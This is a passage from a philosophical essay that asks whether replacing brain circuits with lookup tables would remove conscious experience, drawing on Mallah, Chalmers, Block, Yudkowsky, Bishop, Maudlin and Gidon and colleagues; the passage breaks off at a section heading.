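Bostrom distinguishes a fractional quantity of an experience from a fragment of one. If engineers duplicate a segment of a conscious computer, he thinks a fragment of its experience exists twice, as long as the segment could have generated that fragment on its own. A single logic gate is far too simple to do so. By the same test, a very small subcircuit would have no experience of its own for a table to remove. But a larger one might, and losing that experience would leave the person's overall experience without some of its content.

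### Mallah's partial brain

Mallah argues that parts of an experience can go missing in this way without the person being able to tell. He imagines removing more and more of a brain while, by luck, the signals the removed parts would have sent still arrive at the cut edges. The remaining part therefore does exactly what it would have done in the intact brain. He then asks what it would be like to be that remaining part as it shrinks to nothing.

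The intact brain is fully conscious, and once none of it is left, there is no consciousness. Mallah thinks that as the brain shrinks, consciousness can't stay the same, and he finds it implausible that it would vanish all at once. He concludes that it must gradually diminish.

He uses the sum of 23 and 45 to illustrate what remains. The intact brain works out that the answer is 68 and that it didn't need to carry. Once certain components are removed, the partial brain has only "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_. I didn't need to carry the one."

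The column-by-column adder described earlier shows how part of an experience could go missing unnoticed. To add the tens, the partial brain needs a carry from the units, and the signals at the cut edge supply a carry of 0. If the sum had been 27 plus 45, those signals would have supplied a carry of 1, and the partial brain would have reached "2_ plus 4_ equals 7_" and believed that it had carried a one. In both cases it believes it has added two-digit numbers, although it doesn't know the units.

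The partial brain's knowledge of the sum's tens is as definite as before, but it knows nothing about the units. Mallah thinks that consciousness likewise becomes partial rather than fading as a whole. He offers the sum as an illustration, not a proof, and admits that the remaining consciousness might become more "fuzzy" as parts disappear.

Even then, Mallah says, the partial brain couldn't detect the change. To notice a gap, some of the remaining tissue would have to behave differently than it does in the intact brain, and the supplied signals prevent this. A belief stays the same until the parts that support it are removed, even if it has become false. If someone removed the visual system but left the centre for beliefs about one's own mind, the partial brain would falsely believe that it was having visual experiences. He concludes that there is no unified "mind's eye", or inner observer,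 that would see that something was missing.

Zuboff drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same case, in which an empty shell happens to send the impulses that the visual cortex would have sent. He and Mallah can agree about what every remaining neuron does, but they disagree about whether visual experience depends on activity in the visual areas themselves or only on its effects elsewhere. A neural holist would also question Mallah's picture, because the tissue that handles the tens might not keep its share of the experience as the brain-wide pattern around it disappears.

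A lookup table might also remove much less than Mallah does, because he takes away everything that deals with the units, including whatever would have remembered the 8. If a table replaces only the circuit that adds the units, it sends the 8 to the rest of the brain, and the person knows the answer is 68. They may also know that the digits were 3 and 5, since those signals came from outside the circuit. At most, they have lost the experience of working out that 3 and 5 make 8.

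The table also responds correctly to other digits, whereas the signals in Mallah's case are right only by luck. Mallah is a functionalist. In his reply to the philosopher Mark Bishop, he treats parts that merely run through a fixed sequence of states as equivalent to missing parts, but that doesn't commit him to treating a table the same way. He explains how a loss could go unnoticed, but his argument gives a functionalist no reason to think a table would cause one.

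He does offer a reply to opponents of functionalism, who could say that only the biological part of a half-artificial brain is conscious, and that experience becomes more and more partial as the replacement proceeds. Someone who accepts silicon neurons but thinks that a lookup table contributes no experience could give the same reply.

### How much the person's word is worth

Chalmers would again appeal to the observation that rational, unimpaired people are not systematically mistaken about their own experience. If Joe could be so wrong, consciousness and cognition would be much less closely connected than they appear to be.

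The objection is strongest when the error is large. Joe is wrong about the colours, the noise and his headache. Someone whose units adder has been replaced by a lookup table would be right about all of these, as well as about the digits and the answer. Their only mistake might be believing that they had experienced one step of a sum. People could make that mistake and still be generally right about their experience, but losing all vision without noticing would be much harder to reconcile with their being generally right.

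Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, raise a different problem, about proposed tests for conscious machines. The doubts about a machine that make people need such a test should also make them distrust the test. They call this an "audience problem", and Schwitzgebel applies a version of it to the fading qualia argument.

The argument is for people who are unsure whether Robot, the all-silicon duplicate, is conscious. Robot says it is, and anyone who trusted its word wouldn't need an argument. So these people must think Robot could say this and be wrong. They should then have the same doubt about a person who has all but one of their neurons replaced with silicon.

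Any fading would presumably be over by that stage, so Schwitzgebel considers two people nearer the middle of the series who differ very little. One would clearly be unconscious if Robot is, and the other might still have some experience. The audience has no reason to trust the unconscious one's reports, and it is unclear why they should trust the other's when the two are so similar. They could extend their trust in ordinary humans along the series, or their distrust of Robot back towards the humans, but the story gives no basis for deciding where to stop.

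Insisting that genuine introspection is never wrong doesn't help, because the audience would then have to ask whether the people in the middle are introspecting or only producing the same words.

Schwitzgebel also develops his earlier suggestion that introspection could miss a change if the signals reaching it stayed the same. In his deliberately simple model, an introspection module might check whether the visual areas are producing an experience of red. If silicon has replaced those areas, it returns the same signal the neurons would have sent, and the module produces the judgment that there is an experience of red, whether or not there is one. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns the red light green. The viewer would judge the tree to be green even with perfect eyesight.

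A lookup table is designed to return the same output as the neurons it replaces, so the patient will say the same things whether or not some of the experience has gone. What they say is therefore no evidence either way. If a friend thought before the operation that there was a 30 per cent chance of some loss, hours of conversation with the patient afterwards should not change that estimate.

That does not refute Chalmers, because he relies on the general regularity and not on Joe's testimony. But the evidence for that regularity comes from people in whom the signals that reach introspection have their usual causes. The sceptic asks whether it still holds when a device sends those signals. Chalmers can reply that it is simpler to suppose that it does. Schwitzgebel agrees that it would be more elegant if everyone in the series were conscious and described their experience accurately, and he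 accepts a conclusion like Chalmers's on other grounds. But he argues that people who doubt Robot's consciousness already suspect that nature may not be so elegant.

### Would a real loss change what people say?

In the comments on *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, Yudkowsky wrote that if an emulation lacked consciousness, he would expect what was left of the person to notice. Another participant pointed out that some people with brain damage can't recognise their own condition, even when shown convincing proof. Yudkowsky granted that this could happen, but still predicted "severe deficits in writing philosophy papers about consciousness".

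Yudkowsky reasons that consciousness causes people to talk about consciousness, so interfering with it should also affect what they say about it. Suppose engineers copy a brain synapse by synapse, without trying to make the copy discuss its experiences, and it discusses them anyway. Yudkowsky thinks it must do so for the same reason we do. Otherwise, the engineers would have removed the original cause of the talk and accidentally introduced a different one with exactly the same effect.

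A lookup table is built to match the circuit it replaces. Its designers fill the rows with the circuit's own outputs so that the rest of the brain, including the parts that produce talk about experience, will carry on as before. Yudkowsky himself allows that an attempt to match only outward behaviour might succeed for reasons unlike ours.

Another commenter in the same discussion makes the point with a dialysis machine, which does a kidney's work without nephrons, the kidney's tiny filtering units. Nephrons still do the filtering in a kidney. Similarly, experience might help cause what people ordinarily say, even if a table can cause them to say it without the experience. Someone replied that engineers design dialysis machines as substitutes, whereas a faithful copy of the neurons has no added machinery for imitating talk of experience. That is a good defence of brain emulations, but a table,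 like the dialysis machine, is designed as a substitute.

The person's speech can't settle whether the lookup table removes any experience, because the thought experiment stipulates that their speech stays the same. If every loss of experience disturbs speech, the table removes nothing. A sceptic will reject that premise and say that a loss disturbs speech only when nothing takes over the missing part's effects.

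Memory might not reveal the change either. One participant argued that if tomatoes looked different and the person couldn't say so, their memory must have changed too, because otherwise they could compare today's tomatoes with yesterday's. But even if the person's memories were intact and stored outside the replaced circuit, the brain would be comparing them with signals from the table. Those are the same signals the neurons would have sent, so the person would judge that nothing had changed.

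### People who deny that they are blind

Some patients are unaware of their own impairments, a condition called anosognosia. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual cortex leaves people blind, yet they insist that they can see. They may walk into things and describe objects that are not there. Mogensen says that Chalmers therefore needs to explain why unnoticed blindness would be so much harder to accept in Joe's case.

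Chalmers answers that these patients, unlike Joe, have impaired reasoning. But Schwitzgebel agrees with Ned Block that what has happened to Joe is itself a condition that makes introspection unreliable.

Anton syndrome also differs from the replacement scenario because the patients' behaviour is impaired. A patient who says there is a red apple on a plate is guessing or making it up, and anyone watching can see that they can't find it. They are wrong about their surroundings as well as about being able to see. A person with a lookup table in their visual cortex would pick up the apple without fumbling and name its colour correctly. Everything they said about the apple would be true, and they could be wrong only about whether it looked any way to them.

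Anton syndrome shows that people can go on believing they can see after losing their sight, much as the partial brain does when Mallah removes its visual system. It doesn't show that visual experience can disappear while every visual ability remains. Doctors detect unnoticed losses by comparing what patients say with what they can do. If an experience vanished but all of the person's abilities remained, doctors would find no mismatch, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that this never happens.

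Even people with healthy brains may be wrong about how much they experience. Some say that at any moment they are aware of a wide, detailed visual field, along with sounds and the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only one or a few things at a time. If the two groups have similar experiences, one group is badly mistaken about its own. Someone who wrongly believed they had felt themselves add 3 and 5 would be making a much smaller mistake.

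## What does a table for the whole brain imply about a table for a part?

A table that replaces a few thousand neurons leaves most of the person in place, whereas one that replaces the entire brain leaves no part of the person outside the table. Many people find it obvious that the whole-brain table would have no experience. If they are right, there is also reason to doubt that the small table preserves all of the person's experience, because a surgeon could turn it into the large one by extending it to replace one more neuron at a time.

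### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block tries to refute a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it can give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Block describes a machine that can do this but, he thinks, has no intelligence at all.

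A typist can produce only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every string that could pass as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
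3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

In another version, the programmers choose just one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. The strings form a tree, and the machine follows the branch that matches the judge's remarks. The machine is a history table for conversation, since its place in the tree depends only on what the judge has typed so far.

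Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on someone else's intelligence, although the machine's programmers wrote its replies before the judge typed anything. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself.

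Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary sort, not because its answers came from someone else. He says in a footnote that an identical machine created by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. In his view, intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, which may involve general principles for learning and solving problems, though he admits that he can't say much more about it. The processing need not resemble ours, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

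The same method could cover more than conversation. Suppose a creature's eyes deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like old newspaper photographs. There are finitely many possible pictures, and so finitely many sequences in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence, do the same for the other senses, and use the list to control a robot that acted as a person would in every situation. The list would be absurdly large, but Block needs it only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

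### From intelligence to experience

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason. He says in another footnote that his machine has no mental states, which would rule out experiences, but he gives no separate argument for this. His main remark about experience is about a different device, a robot whose computer uses a description of your psychology to work out what you would do. Block doubts that manipulating descriptions of your experiences is a way of having them.

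Concluding that the conversation machine has no experience requires another premise. The premise that only things that can think have experiences would be enough, but it is doubtful, since a newborn baby may feel pain without reasoning about anything. A more promising premise is that experience also depends on rich internal processing. Even then, reasoning and seeing red might depend on different kinds of richness, and nobody can check this while "richness" remains undefined.

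Neither premise implies much about a table that replaces a small part of a brain, because the person still has nearly all of their internal processing and can think. A sceptic needs the narrower claim that an experience depends on rich processing in the circuit that supports it, so rich processing elsewhere cannot make up for a table there. Zuboff would reject this claim for the visual cortex, and nothing in Block's argument supports it.

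### Where the table's answers came from

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, discusses replacing a whole brain with a Giant Lookup Table (GLUT). The table looks like a counterexample to his Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle (GAZP), the view that anyone who traces talk about consciousness back to its causes will generally find a conscious mind. A body with a table for a brain would write philosophy papers about its inner life, yet the machinery inside would do nothing more complicated than release stored balls along switched tracks.

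Yudkowsky responds by asking how such an improbable object came to exist. The obvious way to make one is to run a computational description of a human brain on every possible sequence of inputs and record the outputs. He points out that this would create unimaginable numbers of people, some in extreme pain and most driven mad by inputs that made no sense. The content of the papers about consciousness would then come from conscious people, just as the words heard on a mobile phone come from the caller.

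A philosopher might reply that someone generated the table at random. Yudkowsky asks how anyone found a table that matched a human being among all the useless ones. If a procedure picked it out by design, he thinks the procedure was probably conscious. If the philosopher stipulates that it turned up by chance, then the philosopher's own mind singled it out. He allows that such a table might really arise by pure chance, but thinks it would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

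This explains well why the table produces talk about experience, but it doesn't settle whether any experience occurs while the table runs. One commenter asked whether two physically identical tables could differ in consciousness because of how they were made. Yudkowsky can avoid saying that they could by holding that neither table is conscious, and that if people made one from a brain, the experience occurred while they were making it. But another commenter, Psy-Kosh, asked why the same reasoning wouldn't place a humanlike AI's consciousness in the process that built it. To answer, Yudkowsky needs some difference between how the AI works and how the table works, which brings the argument back to the richness that Block left unexplained.

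The appeal to the table's origin is even weaker when the table replaces only a subcircuit. To fill in the rows, engineers need to run a copy of that circuit on every pattern of signals, but not a copy of the whole person. By Bostrom's test for fragments of experience, a very small circuit running on its own would have none. A neural holist would say the same of a much larger one. So there may have been no experience during construction either. If there was some, it belonged to the copies and would not restore any experience the patient had lost.

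### Tables with a memory

Yudkowsky wrote that he could not recall anyone claiming that a giant lookup table was conscious, but several commenters then claimed it. Much of their disagreement with the others was about memory. One sceptic, PK, pointed out that a simple table filled in today can't return the value of x if someone enters x = 4 tomorrow and asks for x later. A history table avoids this problem, and so does a transition table for the whole brain, which Larry D'Anna wrote out as a short program.

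Another commenter argued that a table with such a memory is equivalent to a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A Turing machine can carry out any computation, so if some computation is enough for consciousness, the table could be conscious. The commenter thought philosophers brought up giant tables only because such tables sound too silly to be conscious, which discourages readers from working out what the tables would have to do.

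The commenter is right that a table with a memory can hold beliefs about the past, at least in the sense of responding appropriately to past events. But the comparison with a Turing machine proves less than it seems to. A Turing machine's rule table can be very small because most of a long computation consists of changes to separate squares of the tape, whereas a transition table for a brain has an enormous number of rules, and its only memory may be a single marker. Both can produce the same outputs if the computation needs only a limited amount of memory, but someone who thinks experience depends on the intervening steps will see a large difference between them.

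Nick, another participant, asked which experience a conscious table would have. An impersonator who knew exactly what you would say in any situation would match the same table as you, while having very different private thoughts. So would someone exactly like you who often thought about a secret but would never mention it or act on it. Psy-Kosh suspected that the impersonator would in effect be running a copy of you in their head. Nick replied that the impersonator would still have other thoughts besides yours. A defender of conscious tables could say that the table has only the experiences common to everyone who matches it, but it is unclear what those would be. A table for part of a brain raises the same difficulty, because two circuits can work differently inside and still send identical signals to the rest of the brain.

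### Merging the tables

Psy-Kosh also suggested connecting small tables to the giant one by starting with a small table for each cluster of neurons and gradually merging the clusters. Another commenter noticed that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar suggestion in his book *Mind Children*. The full series might go like this.

1. A surgeon replaces every neuron in the brain with its own transition table.
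2. Engineers merge the tables in pairs, so that each new table does the work of two neurons.
3. They continue until there is one table for each cortical column, a small block of cortex containing thousands of neurons.
4. They merge the columns into regions, such as the early visual cortex.
5. They merge the regions into one table for the whole brain.

If the number of neurons the tables cover doubles at each round, 37 rounds are enough to cover a hundred billion neurons. The muscles receive the same signals throughout, so the person's behaviour never changes.

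The simplest merge involves two neurons. Suppose neuron A fires if its outside line is on or B has just fired, and neuron B fires if its outside line is on and A has just fired. Each neuron's table needs four rows. To merge the two tables, the engineers give each combination of recent activity a label.

| A has just fired | B has just fired | Label |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 |
| yes | no | 2 |
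| no | yes | 3 |
| yes | yes | 4 |

The merged table has sixteen rows, one for each combination of a label and a setting of the two outside lines. If the current label is 2 and both lines are on, the row lists label 4 as the next state, along with the signals that A and B would have sent to other neurons, which the device then sends. Before the merge, B fired in this situation partly because it had received a signal from A. After the merge, the device replaces the 2 with a 4 without any signal passing from A to B.

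### Components and labels

Chalmers has a precise way of describing what disappears when the tables merge. He developed it in response to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, agrees that some descriptions of computation are too easy to satisfy. A finite-state automaton, for example, is a set of rules of the form

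(S, I) → (S′, O)

where S is the current internal state, I the input, S′ the next state and O the output. Each state is a single label without any parts. A physical system implements the automaton if its own states can be matched to the labels in such a way that every rule holds reliably, including the rules that never come into play on a particular occasion.

Chalmers shows how little this requires. Suppose one machine outputs zero for every number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero. Add to the simple machine a list of all its inputs so far and a dial with many positions. We can match each possible list to the state the prime-testing machine would have reached after those inputs, and use the dial positions to match any remaining states. The simple machine now implements the prime-testing automaton, although it never tests whether a number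 is prime.

By the same method, a history table may count as implementing any finite-state description of a person. Chalmers finds it troubling that even an infinite lookup table might be as conscious as we are, and he concludes that finite-state automata are the wrong basis for a theory of mind.

He proposes combinatorial-state automata instead. The internal state of one of these is a list of components,

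[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

and each component has its own rule, which determines its next value from the previous values and the inputs. Often only a few neighbouring components matter. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules say. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, explains that these automata are no more powerful if they are finite, since a finite-state automaton can always produce the same outputs. A list of a thousand components with ten possible values each becomes 10^1000 labels. But the list captures causal organisation at a much finer grain.

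Before the two neurons in the example merge, their state is the list [A, B]. Afterwards it is a label from 1 to 4, which counts as one component because Chalmers requires a separate region for each component. He uses this requirement to rule out a general kind of redefinition, which here would mean defining "A has just fired" as "the label is 2 or 4" and "B has just fired" as "the label is 3 or 4". If such definitions were enough, every system that implemented the labels would automatically implement the list, and the list would add nothing. With the requirement, each merge leaves the brain with one fewer component, until only one remains.

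A table that kept a separate digit for each neuron, stored the digits in different places and overwrote them all at once would seem to satisfy Chalmers's conditions. But he suggests that a better definition might require a uniform causal mechanism behind each of an automaton's rules, to exclude certain astronomically large systems that satisfy the present definition in a contrived way. A table that handles each combination of digits with a different row might also fail to meet this requirement, but he leaves the details for future work.

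Curtis Brown objects that combinatorial-state automata don't represent algorithms clearly and can perform any computation in a single step. If he is right, a system can have many components and still skip the intermediate steps that a sceptic cares about. The sceptic then has to say that experience depends on the brain's particular pattern of interaction, not just on having many interacting parts. Chalmers calls it plausible, but not obvious, that minds arise from causal organisation. His distinction identifies something that merging destroys, but it doesn't establish that experience depends on it.

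### What each answer costs

If the fading qualia argument works at every merge, no merge removes any experience, and the final table is as conscious as the person was. If the final table has no experience, at least one merge removed some of the person's experience.

The simplest response is to accept that the final table is conscious, in which case a small table presumably removes no experience either. Anyone who accepts this has to believe that replacing one label with another can be a headache, and has to answer Nick's question about whose headache it is. They also come close to saying that behaviour alone determines experience. Chalmers points out that any two finite-state automata with the same input-output relation both implement a simpler automaton with that relation. If experience depends only on that simpler automaton, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances must have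 the same experiences, even if different things happen inside their heads.

A biological theorist can resist the argument at the start by saying that experience had gone by the time the last neuron was replaced. Someone who already denies that silicon neurons can support experience needs no further assumption to say this. But then the merging doesn't explain the loss of experience, and the theorist's objection applies as much to a chip as to a lookup table.

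Anyone who thinks experience survives when each neuron is replaced by its own table, but not when a single table replaces the whole brain, must say that experience vanished at one merge or faded over many. Joining tables two at a time takes almost a hundred billion merges, and it is hard to believe that any one of them ends all experience. A theory of consciousness might single out a merge that removes, for instance, the last signals passing between two regions. The theory would still have to explain why all experience depended on those signals when the device still produces all their effects.

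If experience fades, people in the middle of the series seem to be mistaken about their own experience, as Joe is. But if Block is right that a giant table doesn't think, the ability to make judgements also disappears somewhere in the series. Late in the series, a device may make a mouth say that the apple looks bright red without anyone sincerely judging that it does. Nobody is then mistaken, because thought and experience fade together.

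This answer helps someone who doubts that the giant table has experience much more than someone who doubts that a small table preserves it. If the only table is in the visual cortex, the circuits that form judgements are untouched, and a person who had lost some visual experience really would be mistaken about it. So the fading qualia argument is strongest early in the series, where the small table belongs.

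One could instead say, as Mogensen does about chips, that there is no fact about when experience ends. A supporter would then have to say how much of the brain-wide pattern the merges can remove before it becomes unclear whether the person is conscious.

Even if the final table certainly has no experience, the first few merges may not have removed any. Suppose a person's experience depends on how cortical columns affect one another and not on what happens inside each column. Then engineers could merge the neurons within each column without removing any experience, and the loss would begin only when they started merging the columns. Replacing a thousand neurons in one column with a table would therefore remove no experience, even though a table for the whole brain would be unconscious.

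If every merge instead removes an equal share of experience, the loss from one small table would be proportional to the table's share of the brain. But equal shares are an extra assumption. The order of merging may also matter, because engineers can merge tables evenly across the brain or let a single table spread outwards from one place. The second method includes a stage that matches the case of the patient with one small table. At that stage, a local theory of experience would predict that the patient loses nearly everything that one circuit contributed but keeps the rest of their experience.

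## Does it matter what the circuit would have done with other inputs?

A lookup table uses very few of its rows on any one occasion. Suppose a table has replaced the circuit a person uses to add two-digit numbers. When the person adds 23 and 45, the replacement reads one row and does not use the other 9,999. A recording of that sum would send the same signals to the rest of the brain, but the table would also have given the right answer to other sums.

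Functionalists usually think this difference matters, because they hold that a system runs a program only if it would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. But several thought experiments suggest that experience can't depend on responses that never happen. If so, the unused rows contribute nothing to the person's experience of the sum, and they give the table no advantage over a recording.

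### Why functionalists need the other inputs

Without this requirement, almost anything could count as running almost any program. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) explains why with a simple machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel with three positions moves to the next position once a second unless someone applies a brake. With the brake off, six successive readings are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3.

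Over the same period, an ordinary counter goes from 1 to 6. Following Putnam, Bishop matches two of the counter's readings to each position of the wheel.

| Counter reading | Wheel position |
|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | 1 |
| 2 or 5 | 2 |
| 3 or 6 | 3 |

Under this matching, the counter goes through the wheel's whole sequence, and each of its states causes the next. Putnam's rock could replace the counter, because it also passes through a series of distinct states, and a much longer list would match those states to the states of a brain simulation.

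Chalmers objects that such a system reproduces only a single run. In this example, the counter has nothing that corresponds to the brake. If someone had applied the brake after two seconds, the wheel would have stayed where it was, but the counter would have kept going. The objection works only if it matters what would have happened with the brake on, even though nobody applied it.

### Bishop's robots

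Bishop argues that what a circuit would have done with other inputs can't matter to experience. He imagines a robot whose program copies the fine-grained organisation of a conscious system, and supposes that the robot has experiences. It repeatedly reports the colour of a red square in front of its camera. The program has many branches, and the input determines which ones it follows. Since the square never changes, Bishop can tell which branches the program won't follow, and he deletes them one at a time until only a fixed sequence of steps is left. The robot still reports a red square, but it would now do so even if someone put a blue circle there.

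If experience required sensitivity to other inputs, the original robot would see bright red and the final one would not, so the experience would have to change somewhere along the series. But any two neighbouring robots differ only in code that neither runs. Bishop finds it implausible that this code could affect what a robot experiences, so he concludes that the experience is the same throughout. He then uses Putnam's matching to find the final robot's sequence of states in an arbitrary object. If the robot has experiences, he says, so does every physical system that is open to outside influences. He therefore rejects functionalism, because it would attribute experience to far too many things.

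The deletions alone do not justify the step from the final robot to the rock. They remove only unused routes, so the robot's working parts still act on one another as before. A rock has nothing that corresponds to those working parts. Someone who thinks experience depends on the interactions that actually take place can accept that none of the deletions affects experience and still deny that the rock has any.

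Chalmers had also objected that the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by imagining a fault in the original robot. Its camera normally sends pictures to a frame store, a memory that holds the current image. The link between them breaks, and the store always holds a red square. The robot would then report a red square whatever was in front of it. But it would run the same program on the same data as when it sees a real red square, so Bishop thinks its experience would be the same too.

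He may well be right about the robot with the broken link, but its program is intact. That program would have reported a blue circle if the frame store had held one, whereas the stripped program would not. A functionalist can say that the first robot is hallucinating a red square and that the stripped robot has stopped running the program.

### Would the stripped robot believe anything?

Chalmers's main reply, which Mallah quotes, is that the fading qualia argument can't be adapted in this way because it applies only if the subject's beliefs stay the same along the series. Chalmers thinks removing the unused routes would plausibly destroy the beliefs gradually. Experience could then fade along with them without anyone being badly mistaken about it.

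Beliefs do seem to depend on what someone would do in other circumstances. A robot that believed the square was red would say no if someone asked whether it was green, and it would reconsider if it learned that the overhead lamp was red. The stripped robot would do neither. Chalmers grants that it may be hard to see how sensitivity to inputs that never arrive could affect consciousness, but adds that it is hard to see how any physical property could.

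Mallah doesn't think this reply covers every case. In his version of the series, engineers start with an artificial brain and replace its components with dummies that run through a predetermined sequence of states. Suppose they have replaced the visual areas but kept the areas that form beliefs about one's own experience. The belief-forming areas still respond normally to their inputs, so the person's beliefs about their experience should stay the same. If the dummies have removed the visual experience, the person is now wrong about it, which is what Chalmers was trying to avoid. If they haven't, visual experience doesn't require the visual areas to be sensitive to other inputs.

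Mallah adds that people who deny consciousness to silicon could give the same reply, saying that silicon chips also gradually destroy beliefs while leaving behaviour unchanged. They would need a different reason, since the chips preserve the dispositions that the dummies remove. Mallah thinks dualists already have one, because they believe that a functional duplicate without qualia would have no beliefs either.

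His own answer to Bishop is to give up the premise that conscious beings can't be so mistaken. He argues that for a functionalist, a dummy component is equivalent to a missing one, so experience could disappear piece by piece without the person noticing, as in his partial brain case. Bishop therefore can't infer that the experience survives just because it wouldn't vanish all at once.

This answer fits Mallah's dummies better than Bishop's deletions. A component that has lost one of its thousand possible responses is neither intact nor missing, and Mallah doesn't explain how much it would contribute. Bishop would also deny that a component that goes through its usual states for the usual reasons is equivalent to a missing one. Mallah gives functionalists a consistent account of how experience could disappear along the series, but he gives no independent reason to think unused responses matter.

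### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, approaches the same issue by asking how little a machine has to do to run a program. He criticizes the computational theory of consciousness, which holds that a system's experience depends on the program it runs. He argues that its supporters can't consistently accept all of the following claims.

- Any machine that runs a certain program on certain data has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
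- A machine can have that experience only if it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
- Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, during that period. Adding an object that doesn't interact with a system therefore can't change its experience.

Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara that runs the program. Klara stores its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. He rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during one particular run. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later place in the row and joins the two with a pipe so that their contents always match. He then builds another machine, Olympia, as follows.

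1. An arm travels along the row from left to right, filling and emptying the troughs as Klara did. It ignores what they contain, so it is in effect a recording of Klara's run.
2. Each trough has a float, which Maudlin sets at the height the water had in that run. The float moves only if the water is at a different level when the arm arrives.
3. A chain joins each float to a complete copy of Klara, which has a wooden block jammed in its gears at the corresponding step. If the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy takes over.

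Olympia would respond correctly to any data, so it runs the program. If it receives the original data, none of the floats moves and every copy of Klara stays still, and according to the computational theory Olympia has a toothache. Disconnecting the copies would not change this physical activity, but the arm would no longer compute anything of interest, so according to the theory there should be no toothache.

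Maudlin argues that two machines can have the same activity even if they would have behaved differently with other data, which a defender might deny. He gives the example of a pinball table. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, its path stays the same and so does a physicist's explanation of it, although a ball that started differently might now go elsewhere.

Disconnecting so much machinery may seem like a large change, so he also describes very small ones. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy, so that it doesn't touch them but would jam the copy if it started. Or the chains could rust until they would snap under any strain. After either change, Olympia would no longer count as running the program, even though everything that happens during the run would be the same. According to the computational theory, the toothache would disappear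 as soon as the chains became too weak.

The same problem arises with brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain on two occasions, and between the recordings someone cuts a connection that plays no part on either occasion. The recordings match exactly, so it seems natural to infer that the person had the same experience both times. But Maudlin says that on the computational theory, the person might have been conscious only the first time.

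Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and that a computational theory is still possible. Supporters of such a theory could also reject his claim about physical activity and say that experience depends on a system's dispositions as well as its activity. Maudlin thinks this is more plausible for intelligence than for a toothache, which occurs at a particular time and is complete while it lasts. He also warns that giving up the claim removes one of the main reasons for accepting silicon neurons as replacements for biological ones. If a piece of metal that touches nothing can end a toothache, it is hard to be confident that replacing nerve fibres with copper wires would make no difference.

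Maudlin thinks the dispositions that go with a certain program may be necessary for consciousness, but that the activity producing the behaviour must itself support them. In Olympia, idle copies of Klara supply them instead. He also discusses a story by Zuboff in which cartridges make unconnected neurons fire at the right times. Neuron B would fire whatever neuron A did, so Maudlin says the neurons no longer run the brain's program. He thinks a brain needs both the right dispositions and active causal links between its parts.

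### Replaying a brain's activity

Neuroscientists have since adapted Zuboff's story to laboratory techniques. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagine a participant who presses a button when she sees a green light, while experimenters record the firing of every neuron in her brain. Later, an electrode in each neuron reproduces the same voltage changes and overrides any influence from other neurons. Her finger presses the button again, because the neurons that control it fire as before. Gidon and colleagues ask whether she also sees green.

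If she still sees green, the experimenters use light to block all the synapses in her brain. This doesn't change the firing, because the electrodes had already stopped the synapses from influencing it. If she still sees green after that, they cut out her visual cortex and replay the recording into both parts of her brain. If that doesn't change her experience either, they can keep dividing the brain until the neurons are scattered far apart.

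People who think that the same neural firing always causes the same experience seem to have no reason to say that the experience ends at any particular step as the neurons are moved apart. But few would accept that widely scattered neurons together have an experience. To avoid that conclusion, they have to say that the experience depends on something besides the firing.

If the participant stops seeing green when the replay begins, the reason could be that her neurons no longer affect one another as they normally do. This seems the most natural point for her experience to end. If it ended only when the experimenters blocked the synapses, it would depend on connections that no longer affected when any neuron fired. If it ended only with the surgery, it would depend on where the neurons were, even though they had already stopped communicating.

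Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with the heart. If electrodes forced every heart muscle cell to repeat its recorded activity, the heart would still pump blood, even though the cells no longer triggered one another. They ask why the brain should be different. But pumping is an effect on the blood, and it corresponds to the participant's button press. The replay reproduces both effects. The dispute is over whether the right activity also produces experience, regardless of what causes that activity.

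Electrodes in the visual cortex allow some blind people to see shapes and colours. This shows that imposed activity can contribute to experience, but the electrodes precisely control only a small number of neurons and leave most of the brain's interactions undisturbed. Gidon and colleagues point out that if those interactions are essential, there must be a limit to how much of the brain a visual implant can usefully control. Beyond that limit, adding electrodes to improve the picture might reduce the experience.

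### An electrode that does nothing

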